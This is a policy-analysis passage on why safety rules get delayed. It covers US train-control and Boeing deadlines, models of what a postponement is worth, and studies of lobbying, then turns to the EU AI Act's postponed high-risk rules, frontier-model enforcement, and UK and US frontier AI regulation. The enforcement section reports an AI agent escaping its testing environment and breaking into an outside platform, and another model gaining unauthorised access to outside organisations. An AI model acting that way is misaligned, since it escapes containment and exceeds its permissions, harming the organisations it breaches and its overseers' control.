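The railways also lobbied hard for more time, and their trade group, the Association of American Railroads, sought at least three more years. In September 2015 several large railways warned Congress that they would stop carrying passengers and poisonous chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. That would have stranded commuters and cut off supplies of chlorine for treating drinking water. The threat was effective partly because the mandate covered only lines with that traffic, so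 a railway without PTC could comply by giving up the traffic.

In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. It let railways apply for up to two more years if they met certain conditions, including having installed the equipment and obtained the radio frequencies. Lobbying and technical obstacles both contributed to the extension, and their effects are hard to separate. Even if Congress had refused, the railways could not have got a national system working in two months. But railways that expected an extension had less reason to hurry in the earlier years.

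In December 2017, during the extension and two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak passenger train derailed in Washington state, killing three people. The NTSB said PTC could have prevented the derailment, TribLive reports. Roll Call's *Train safety technology hasn't quite reached the station* (2019) reported that in December 2019 PTC was running on 92% of the required network, but that commuter railways were using it on fewer than half of their tracks. NTSB (2021) confirmed that the railways met the final deadline of 31 December 2020.

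The railways took twelve years to install PTC after the 2008 law required it. Congress had originally allowed seven, and the deadline was then extended by five. PTC is usually described as fifty years late, but that is counted from a recommendation that was not binding. The conditions on the extension probably helped get PTC installed, because a railway had to show progress to get the last two years. The restraint rule's deadlines had moved without any such condition.

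### The Boeing deadline

Congress can also drop a requirement instead of extending its deadline. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a 2020 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from approving new airliner designs after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Such a system sorts cockpit warnings by urgency, so that pilots facing several alarms know which to deal with first. As the date approached, two variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting approval. Boeing lobbied for an exemption, arguing that pilots would be safer with the same cockpit across the whole MAX family. This argument had some force, since pilots often switch between variants. Boeing's chief executive also said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people who died in the crashes opposed the change. In December 2022 Congress exempted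 both variants in a spending law and set no later date for them to have the alerting system. The law did require other improvements, including a way to silence false stall warnings, and Boeing had to fit these to older MAX aircraft as well.

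## How much of the delay is due to lobbying

Boeing had an obvious financial reason to fight its deadline, as does almost any firm that faces an expensive safety requirement. The size of that incentive is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to show that lobbying delays a measure. Most researchers have counted meetings or compared drafts of rules to measure who reaches regulators and how rules change, rather than how long rules take.

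### What a postponement is worth

Suppose a safety measure costs K to install and c a year to run, and a firm can earn a return of r a year on money it has not yet spent. In today's money, putting the measure off by T years saves the firm

saving = (1 − e^(−rT)) × (K + c/r)

The firm still pays K eventually, but it can use the money until then. It never pays the running costs for the years of delay.

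The vent filters that NRC staff recommended in 2012 would have cost $15 million at each of 31 reactors, or $465 million in all. With no running costs, a return of 7% and a delay of five years,

saving = (1 − e^(−0.35)) × $465 million ≈ $137 million

or $4.4 million a reactor. Power Magazine's *NRC Delays Action on Vent Plan, Directs Staff to Study Options* mentions other estimates of $30 million or more, which would at least double the saving. At a return of 3% it would be only $65 million. A reactor that closes before the new deadline never needs a filter and saves the full $15 million, so delay is worth most to owners of plants near the end of their lives.

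The harm to the public over the same five years depends on how likely an accident is. The staff's main estimates for public health and for property outside the plant imply an expected loss of about $7 million across the 31 reactors. If accidents were ten times as frequent, the loss would be $73 million. The staff's simulation with $33 billion of economic damage, combined with the higher value for radiation doses that the NRC was considering, gives a loss of about $140 million, roughly what the owners would save.

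The owners save the same amount whichever of these estimates is right. An owner would also lose its plant in a serious accident, which gives it some reason to want protection, but the plant's neighbours would bear much of the loss.

A postponement benefits every owner, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A trade association solves it by collecting dues from its members and lobbying for all of them. A campaign that raised the chance of a five-year delay by ten percentage points would be worth almost $14 million to the industry. The plants' neighbours have a free-rider problem too, but the expected loss to each of them is so small that few would pay dues to prevent it.

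The same reasoning applies to lawsuits. In 1991, the legal scholars Sidney Shapiro and Thomas McGarity calculated what an industry could save by appealing an OSHA standard. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes the passage. Appeals delayed OSHA's standards by two years on average. At 8% interest, the delay would save the industry in their example $320,000, so its trade association could pay lawyers up to $640 an hour and still save money. When a lawsuit delays a standard, the industry keeps this saving even if it loses.

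### Capture theory and its critics

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He was thinking largely of rules that keep out competitors. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, contrasts this "anti-competitive" capture with "corrosive" capture, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's term for cases where firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. An industry that delayed a worthwhile safety rule for years would be an example of corrosive capture.

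Capture theorists argue that firms are better organised than the public because a safety rule's costs fall on a few firms that know exactly what they will pay, while its benefits are spread thinly over many people. Regulators also depend on firms for information, since often only the company knows how its equipment works or what a change would cost. Officials who deal with the same companies for years may adopt the industry's outlook even if no one offers them a job or a gift. The lawyer Richard Olney predicted this for the Interstate Commerce Commission, the early federal regulator of railways. He thought the older such a commission became, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

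Carpenter and Moss think capture is much less common than ordinary business influence. A regulator may concede a dozen technical details and still impose a rule that costs the industry a great deal and protects the public. They also object that people who allege capture tend to recommend deregulation without considering whether a better-designed agency might solve the problem. The legal scholar Steven Croley adds that few high-stakes agency decisions now escape public attention.

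Regulatory capture is too easy an explanation for delay, because almost any late rule benefits the firms it would have covered. Those firms also benefit when the agency is late because it is short of staff or unsure of the science.

### Access and influence

Wagner and colleagues examined 90 rules that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industrial plants. They chose EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting gifts and promises of jobs. Law students went through the agency's records and counted every logged contact with an outside group.

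EPA logged an average of 170 contacts with industry before publishing a proposal, compared with nine with state regulators and fewer than one with public-interest groups. About half of the industry contacts involved formal requests for information from EPA. Industry also sent 81% of the comments on the proposals, while public-interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules.

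The students then classified the significant changes that EPA made after reading the comments, and 83% of these changes weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes. This suggests industry influenced the rules, but the study has several weaknesses. EPA rarely named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed weakening changes came from industry. They could not measure how much each change mattered, and the students sometimes disagreed about how to classify the changes. An agency may also propose an unusually strict rule so that it has something to concede.

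The study's closest measure of delay comes from EPA's revisions to final rules. EPA revised about 70% of the rules at least once, and about 13% of the revisions had titles containing words such as "stay" or "exemption". The researchers inferred from the titles that those revisions helped industry, but they could not reliably tell who had prompted EPA's revisions.

White House review offers better evidence, because the drafts before and after it can be compared. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined 1,526 final rules that the Office of Management and Budget reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups had lobbied the office on only 126 of them. For those with usable records, they compared the draft and final texts with plagiarism software and found that an average of 18% of the text had changed. Their statistical model allowed for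 the possibility that lobbied rules already differed from the rest.

Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change. Haeder and Yackee's estimate for meetings attended only by public-interest groups was larger, at 5 points, but it was not statistically significant. There was only about one such meeting for every four lobbied rules, so the estimate was very imprecise and does not show that these groups had no influence.

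Haeder and Yackee acknowledge that the association they found may not be causal, and they did not measure whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. Two earlier studies of White House review did not conclude that lobbying caused changes, but both relied on the reviewing office's own record of whether a rule had changed, which counted even altered punctuation.

The paper also contains some evidence on review times, although it was not a study of delay. Lobbied rules spent longer under review, with an average of about 90 days compared with 55 for all rules, if the figures are in hundreds of days, as they appear to be. Lobbying may have prolonged the reviews, but a long review also gives groups more time to ask for a meeting, and controversial rules probably attract both more lobbying and longer reviews.

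The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, reports in *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that its 2011 study found 12% of reviews with outside lobbying lasted more than 120 days, the maximum under the executive order. Attributing these overruns to lobbying would also require knowing how often reviews without lobbying overran.

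Dwidar and Thomas (2024) analysed about 2,000 public comments and found that groups lobbied more successfully if they retained former agency officials as lobbyists. This finding, again, is about the content of rules, not their timing.

### Lobbying for regulation

Businesses sometimes ask for regulation. Walters collected all 290 petitions from 2000 to 2016 that asked NHTSA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission or the Agriculture Department's food-safety inspectorate to issue, change or repeal a rule. Businesses filed 170 of the petitions, and 73 of those sought new or stricter requirements, or updates to keep existing ones effective. In 2001, for example, General Motors asked NHTSA to require daytime running lamps on cars and light trucks.

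Large companies were more likely than small ones to ask for regulation, possibly because they can absorb new costs more easily. Reputation may also matter. The National Chicken Council wanted labelling rules for raw stuffed chicken that looks cooked, perhaps because one careless producer could damage the whole industry's sales.

Walters found little evidence that business had captured the three agencies. The agencies mostly ignored ambitious petitions, especially those that might have hurt a petitioner's competitors, and preferred small updates to existing rules. Those updates often relaxed a requirement, so business still benefited more than other groups. The study did not cover environmental regulators, so the finding may not apply to them. A firm with good informal access may also have no need to petition.

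The agencies had not answered 115 of the petitions by the end of the study. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that a petitioner can sue if an agency refuses to make a rule, but judges are more reluctant to intervene when an agency has not yet decided. An agency that wants to avoid a controversial rule therefore has a legal reason to leave a petition unanswered, even if no one has lobbied it.

Campaigners for regulation can sue when an agency misses a legal deadline. Of the 90 air-pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, EPA issued 66 under court orders that followed such lawsuits. The researchers believe environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits. These cases are cheap to bring and easy to win because the court only has to decide whether the law set a date and whether EPA missed it. The clearest outside influence on timing in the study was therefore pressure to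 act sooner.

The environmental groups forced EPA to write the rules but then took little part in deciding what they required. Wagner and colleagues suggest that an agency rushing to meet a court's deadline may rely even more on industry for technical information, so a lawsuit could produce an earlier but weaker rule.

Public campaigns also put pressure on agencies, but mobilising legislators seems to matter more. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions succeed more often when more members of Congress support them, and that these legislators disproportionately support business-led coalitions. Agencies may also respond to lobbying by moving faster. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Potter's research shows that agencies sometimes choose short rulemaking periods to avoid interest-group pressure.

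### Studies of how long rules take

Researchers who have timed rulemaking directly have mostly looked at procedure and politics. Another study by the Yackees, described on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, covered 14,495 federal rules begun between 1988 and 2006 and found that agencies finished most of them well within two years. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a similar finding by the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell that nine of the ten agencies she examined closely took less than two years on average.

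Like the Interior Department's figures, these averages include many routine rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* objects that studies of economically significant rules have consistently found that such rules take many years, and Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts OSHA's average for them at 12.5 years.

Costly rules attract the most lobbying, but they also need more analysis and raise harder legal questions, and either could explain why they are slow. Legal Planet makes the same point about advance notices, which may slow a rule down or may be more common when a rule is already complicated or contentious. Meetings with lobbyists may likewise be a cause of delay or a sign that a rule is difficult. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare equally expensive and difficult rules that faced different amounts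 of lobbying.

The nearest thing to such a comparison is a 2002 study of procedural requirements by Stuart Shapiro. According to The Regulatory Review, he matched American states whose requirements differed and found that partisan politics affected the pace of rulemaking more than the requirements did. This suggests that procedure is not the only cause of delay, but it does not show how much lobbying contributed.

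### What would show that lobbying caused a delay

The argument that lobbying delayed a particular measure would be strong if the evidence showed three things together. First, someone asked officials, on a known date, for more time or for a change that would require more time. Second, the officials then changed their decision, ideally departing from what they had already written down. Third, they had no independent technical reason that would have led them to the same decision. Large lobbying budgets, such as those of AI companies, do not establish any of these things.

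Haeder and Yackee describe a case in which lobbying may have delayed a rule. The Food and Drug Administration was phasing out inhalers that used ozone-depleting gases. In the first substantive paragraph of a document it gave the White House, an outside organisation asked for a later effective date for one common asthma drug. The final rule allowed an extra year, and no public-interest group had lobbied on it. But patients may have needed that time to switch to another medicine, and Haeder and Yackee treat the example as suggestive rather than as proof.

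Applying the same tests to earlier cases gives mixed results:

| Delay or exemption | Contact | What changed | Independent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic car restraints, early 1970s | Carmakers' repeated requests | NHTSA relaxed requirements and moved dates | Some, including an inadequate test dummy |
| Backup cameras, 2011–2014 | Presentation to OIRA, December 2011 | No earlier decision by OIRA on record | Costs exceeded measured benefits |
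| Vent filters, 2013 | Industry briefing, January | Commissioners declined the staff's recommendation in March | Costs were twelve times benefits; expert committee preferred another approach |
| Train control, 2015 | Railways' warning, September | Congress moved the deadline in October | Radio, antenna and compatibility problems |
| Boeing's alerting system, 2022 | Boeing's request for an exemption | Congress exempted two variants | Pilots switch between variants |

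The evidence against the carmakers is strong because Judge Peck confirmed that they had made the requests. Boeing's exemption is also a strong case because the law had already set a date. However, Boeing's safety argument may have persuaded some legislators.

The vote on vent filters is weaker evidence of lobbying's influence than many people think, because the NRC's expert committee took the same side as the industry and the commissioners might have made the same decision without any lobbying. Power Magazine reported that many people saw the vote as a victory for the industry, but it also quoted two officials of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, who said that their objection was technical. That objection could be correct even if it also served the industry's interests.

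For some rules, the dates limit how much of the delay lobbying at one stage can explain. NHTSA issued the camera rule 37 months after its statutory deadline, and the draft spent 19 of those months under White House review. If carmakers caused all 19, their lobbying at that stage would account for about half of the delay. OSHA's silica rule took 19 years from the start of staff work, and White House review took a little over two of them. Even if employers caused all of that review time, it would be little more than a tenth of the total. Lobbying may also have slowed the agencies before and after these reviews, so its total effect could be larger.

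These cases suggest that lobbying is most effective at moving a deadline or removing a requirement that already exists. There is much less evidence that lobbying explains the long delay before a requirement is proposed, partly because informal contacts at that stage leave fewer records.

### Staff, science, caution and elections

When an agency is late with rules that nobody opposes as well as with controversial ones, a staff shortage is a plausible cause. Staffing clearly mattered at OSHA, which moved dozens of people to its ergonomics rule while other standards waited. But a shortage can itself result from politics, because an industry that persuades legislators to cut an agency's budget can slow many rules without lobbying against any particular one.

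Scientific difficulty is easier to check, because there should be a specific question that officials could not yet answer and a study under way to answer it. The Transportation Department's trouble with its crash-test dummy fits this description, but the NRC's long gap between small and large tests of fire wraps does not, because the agency knew what it needed to find out and was slow to do the work. But a scientific reason for delay does not rule out lobbying, as the extra camera tests showed.

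Caution inside an agency is the hardest explanation to separate from lobbying. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, says that OSHA expects strong opposition from industry and deliberately works slowly. The four rules OSHA issued in the period Cato examined took an average of ten years. A search for dated contacts between industry and the agency would miss any influence that expected opposition has. But the law may require some of the work that slows the agency.

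The effect of elections is easier to see, because a rule stops or restarts soon after new officials arrive. Policy on automatic car restraints changed direction under transportation secretaries Coleman, Adams and Lewis in less than five years. Carmakers wanted relief from the requirement throughout that time, so their lobbying alone cannot explain why the policy reversed when it did. Lobbying may still have affected which reasons each secretary found convincing.

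However, the president's party is a poor guide to how agencies respond to business. Wagner and colleagues found, in preliminary results, that EPA was more inclined to weaken air-pollution rules after industry comments under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush. Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed less during White House review under Bush than under Obama, though Bush's agencies may have sent over drafts that already suited the White House.

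### When waiting is worthwhile

Delay can be good policy even when a company asks for it. Regulators may learn that a hazard is smaller than they thought or that another measure works better, and equipment may become cheaper. A mandate can also lock an industry into a mistake that is expensive to undo, whereas a regulator that waits can still act later.

For a measure with no running costs, postponement for one more year makes economic sense if

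r × K + value of what people learn > expected harm during the year

The left side includes r × K because money spent on safety equipment is a cost to society as well as to the firm. For vent filters at a 7% return, r × K is about $33 million a year, while the staff's main estimates put the expected public harm at about $1.6 million a year. On those numbers, society also gained from waiting, even if the delay produced no new information. The owners' financial motive does not make their conclusion wrong.

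The balance was very different for automatic car restraints. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that they would prevent 12,000 deaths a year, which implies that each model year sold without them would eventually lead to about that many deaths. Interest saved on the equipment could hardly compensate for those deaths. Waiting might have helped engineers design airbags that were safer for children, but only if they had used the time to study the problem.

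Companies usually hold much of the information that regulators need, and a company that profits from uncertainty has little reason to resolve it. Delay therefore may not bring the better information that its advocates often assume will arrive by itself. Some facts also become clear only after people start using a technology. A deadline can speed up learning by giving firms a reason to solve problems they would otherwise leave alone.

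A regulator can reduce the harm caused by waiting by requiring cheap temporary protection, setting a date for the next decision and testing the measure on a small scale. Coleman's cancelled trial would have provided evidence on how airbags worked on the road and whether drivers accepted them, and would have protected some people in the meantime.

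## European rules for frontier AI: what was postponed and what was not

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the part of its main AI law that covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring tools. The change took effect six days before companies would have had to comply. The EU did not postpone the rules for frontier models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

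### Two sets of duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect on different dates. One set applies to high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, policing and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, document how they work and show that they meet the Act's requirements.

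The other set applies to general-purpose AI models, the Act's category for models usable for many tasks. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models are considered to pose "systemic risk", so their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US laws.

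A company that builds a hiring tool on its own frontier model therefore has duties of both kinds.

| Duty | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, new | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market by 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
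| Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, replaces the dates for high-risk systems. It does not change the articles that set out the duties of general-purpose model providers, the article on fining them, or the clause that started those duties in August 2025. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is to how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice.

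The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The law requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Without more staff, this added work could slow the office's work on frontier models.

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of new general-purpose AI models had legal duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave nuclear plants similar relief from enforcement over fire protection and repeatedly extended it, whereas the EU's legislators fixed the end date in advance and kept to it.

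### How the high-risk rules came to be postponed

The official reason for the postponement, given in the Omnibus, was that delays in harmonised standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves much of the technical detail to these standards, which European standards bodies write. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

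Governments were responsible for some of that delay, because the Act had given them until August 2025 to name their national authorities and some missed the deadline. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland asked the other member governments to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline or hold off legal action against those that had missed it. The final text did not extend the deadline.

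Companies had been asking for a postponement well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Some governments were worried too, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June, warning that Europe risked falling behind technologically.

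The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. It would have started the high-risk duties once standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Omnibus approaches the finish line* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal. Until then, companies had to decide whether to prepare for an August 2026 deadline that would probably move.

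### Did lobbying cause the postponement?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with what companies had requested. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics and oppose the Omnibus. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, had asked the Commission to delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after the standards appeared. CCIA, another trade group, wanted a similar delay for the Act in general. Meta asked for a pause in implementation and enforcement. The groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

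The same two groups calculated that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). These figures are not specific to AI. Friends of the Earth Europe (2026), another campaign group, gives what appears to be the same count, with 40% of meetings for companies and 29% for business associations. It says the meetings were with members of commissioners' cabinets, who are their personal advisers. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports a later count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that the 13 commissioners involved in simplifying EU law held 84% of their meetings with business and 7.8% with civil society. Business had far more meetings in both counts, but neither shows what anyone said about the AI Act or whether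 it changed the Commission's mind.

Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to Soares that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants in one Commission consultation on AI policy came from industry. At one of the Commission's "reality check" workshops, the organisers asked participants to vote on which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome for industry. The Commission also consulted more widely. Its own summary, published by the Council of the EU, lists three public consultations, an open call for evidence and a panel of small businesses.

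As with train control, the evidence that lobbying caused the postponement is mixed. Companies made requests on known dates, and the Commission proposed a delay four months after ruling out a pause, but the standards were in fact late.

The general-purpose rules also count against a simple lobbying explanation, because they kept their dates even though large technology companies had the most to gain from postponing them. Meta's request covered the whole Act, and CCIA's would have delayed duties until a year after the relevant codes of practice appeared. Companies got a delay where a missing standard supported their case, but not where the Commission had guidance to offer.

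However, late standards do not fully explain the length of the delay. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if standards are missing. The Commission could have tried to shorten the postponement by doing this, although writing good specifications would also have taken time. Lobbying may have made it more willing to choose the longer delay.

### When a postponement becomes permanent

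The Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. By postponing the start date, the Omnibus also lets more systems qualify for this exemption.

Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in March 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. Under the new one, it is exempt because it reached the market before 2 December 2027, and it can stay exempt as long as its design remains much the same. The 16-month postponement could therefore exempt the tool permanently. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave Soares a similar example.

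New copies of an old design are exempt too. According to the Omnibus, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. The American camera rule, by contrast, eventually covered every new car, however old its design.

Vranken predicts that many high-risk systems sold before December 2027 will never have to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies had an incentive to rush risky products to market. Both concerns follow from the text, but how many systems stay exempt permanently will depend on how often companies redesign them. Software usually changes faster than cars or reactors, and a vendor that replaces the AI model inside its hiring tool might lose the exemption. The rule could also discourage a company from making a large improvement, since that would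 bring the whole system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

General-purpose models already on the market on 2 August 2025 must also comply, by 2 August 2027. In nuclear terms, this is a backfit with a two-year deadline. The deadline may matter little in practice, because developers replace their leading models quickly and can withdraw an old one instead of making it comply.

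### The Code of Practice and outside evaluation

The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but gives little detail on how. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, including protection of model weights. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and the feedback process had more than 1,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

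The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began. That gave companies little time to prepare, but legislators did not postpone the duties. The year without enforcement probably made the short notice easier to accept, since companies that were not ready in August 2025 did not face an immediate fine.

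An important question in drafting the Code was whether developers could judge their own models. The third draft, from March 2025, would have required them to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. Under the final Code's narrower requirement, qualified outsiders must carry out evaluations of the model, but the developer makes the overall judgement about risk.

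The final Code also lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similar enough to one already found to be safe. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

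The second exception is reasonable if few organisations can test, for example, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. But a developer influences how many evaluators qualify, because it decides who may test its model and on what terms. If qualified evaluators remain scarce, a developer could follow the Code for years without any outside evaluation.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also investigated the drafting of the Code and concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on" (quoted in Agence Europe, *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). According to Digital Watch, they claimed that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access. The change in the evaluation duty could also reflect doubts about whether there were enough evaluators.

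Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, that X signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

This matters most for outside evaluation, because the Act requires evaluation of the most capable models but does not say that an outsider must do it. The provision for outside evaluators comes from the Code, so the EU has endorsed independent evaluation more weakly than evaluation in general. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which was one way to give a code more force.

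### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order changes and issue fines. If a model poses serious risks, the Commission can restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission has also set up a panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes.

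The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

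The second set shows that many companies had not carried out the simple duty to summarise their training content, which took effect a year earlier. A summary needs no new technology, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, but cooperation alone was evidently not enough to get these companies to comply.

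Two incidents that summer made the safety requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

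Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its duties are written mainly for models that a provider places on the European market, but the OpenAI agent escaped during testing. If the Act does not cover such tests, the EU could enforce its rules on time and still miss some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

As an early step, the AI Office can request information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic. Until the environments are ready, the office will have to rely more on what developers and their chosen evaluators tell it.

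Enforcement could also weaken for political reasons. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so a fine under the AI Act could provoke the same response. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The early requests suggest that the office intends to enforce the rules, but it is not yet clear whether it would penalise a large developer.

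### The UK's promised bill

The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the new government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". This commitment was weaker than the manifesto's, and it had no date.

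In 2025 ministers postponed the bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. This made the task harder, because AI companies and the creative industries disagree about copyright, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. By September 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

The government's AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, but only with developers' voluntary cooperation, because British developers have no statutory duty to let it test a model before release. The British promise never had a compliance date, unlike the EU's high-risk rules, which have been delayed past a date set in law.

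## United States rules for testing and auditing frontier AI

The United States, like Britain, has no national law that makes developers test frontier models or submit to audits. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but never finalized it, and the federal government has since relied on voluntary arrangements. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. By December 2026 only California's main duties were in force, and the first compulsory audits, in Illinois, were not due until 2028. The White House and parts of the technology industry have tried to override state AI laws, mostly without success.

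### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful AI models report on their work. On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for doing this, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, developers would have told the bureau about any large model they were training or planned to start training within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer more detailed questions.

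Those questions would have covered how developers protected their model weights and how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know, for instance, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find exploitable flaws in software or replicate itself. It called the information "vital" for ensuring that AI met strict standards of safety and reliability. The regulator had therefore formally endorsed the measure, which had reached the same stage as OSHA's 2013 silica proposal.

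The rule would not have been hard to carry out. It would have required developers to report the results of any tests they ran, but not to run any. Major developers had also already answered a compulsory survey on similar questions that the bureau sent in January 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before a presidential election. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the bureau seems to have issued neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal. The bureau still had legal power under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, but nobody was now telling the bureau to use it. Because the rule was not final, the new administration could abandon it without giving the reasons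 that the State Farm ruling requires when an agency repeals a rule. The change of president is enough to explain the outcome without any lobbying.

### California drops the audits

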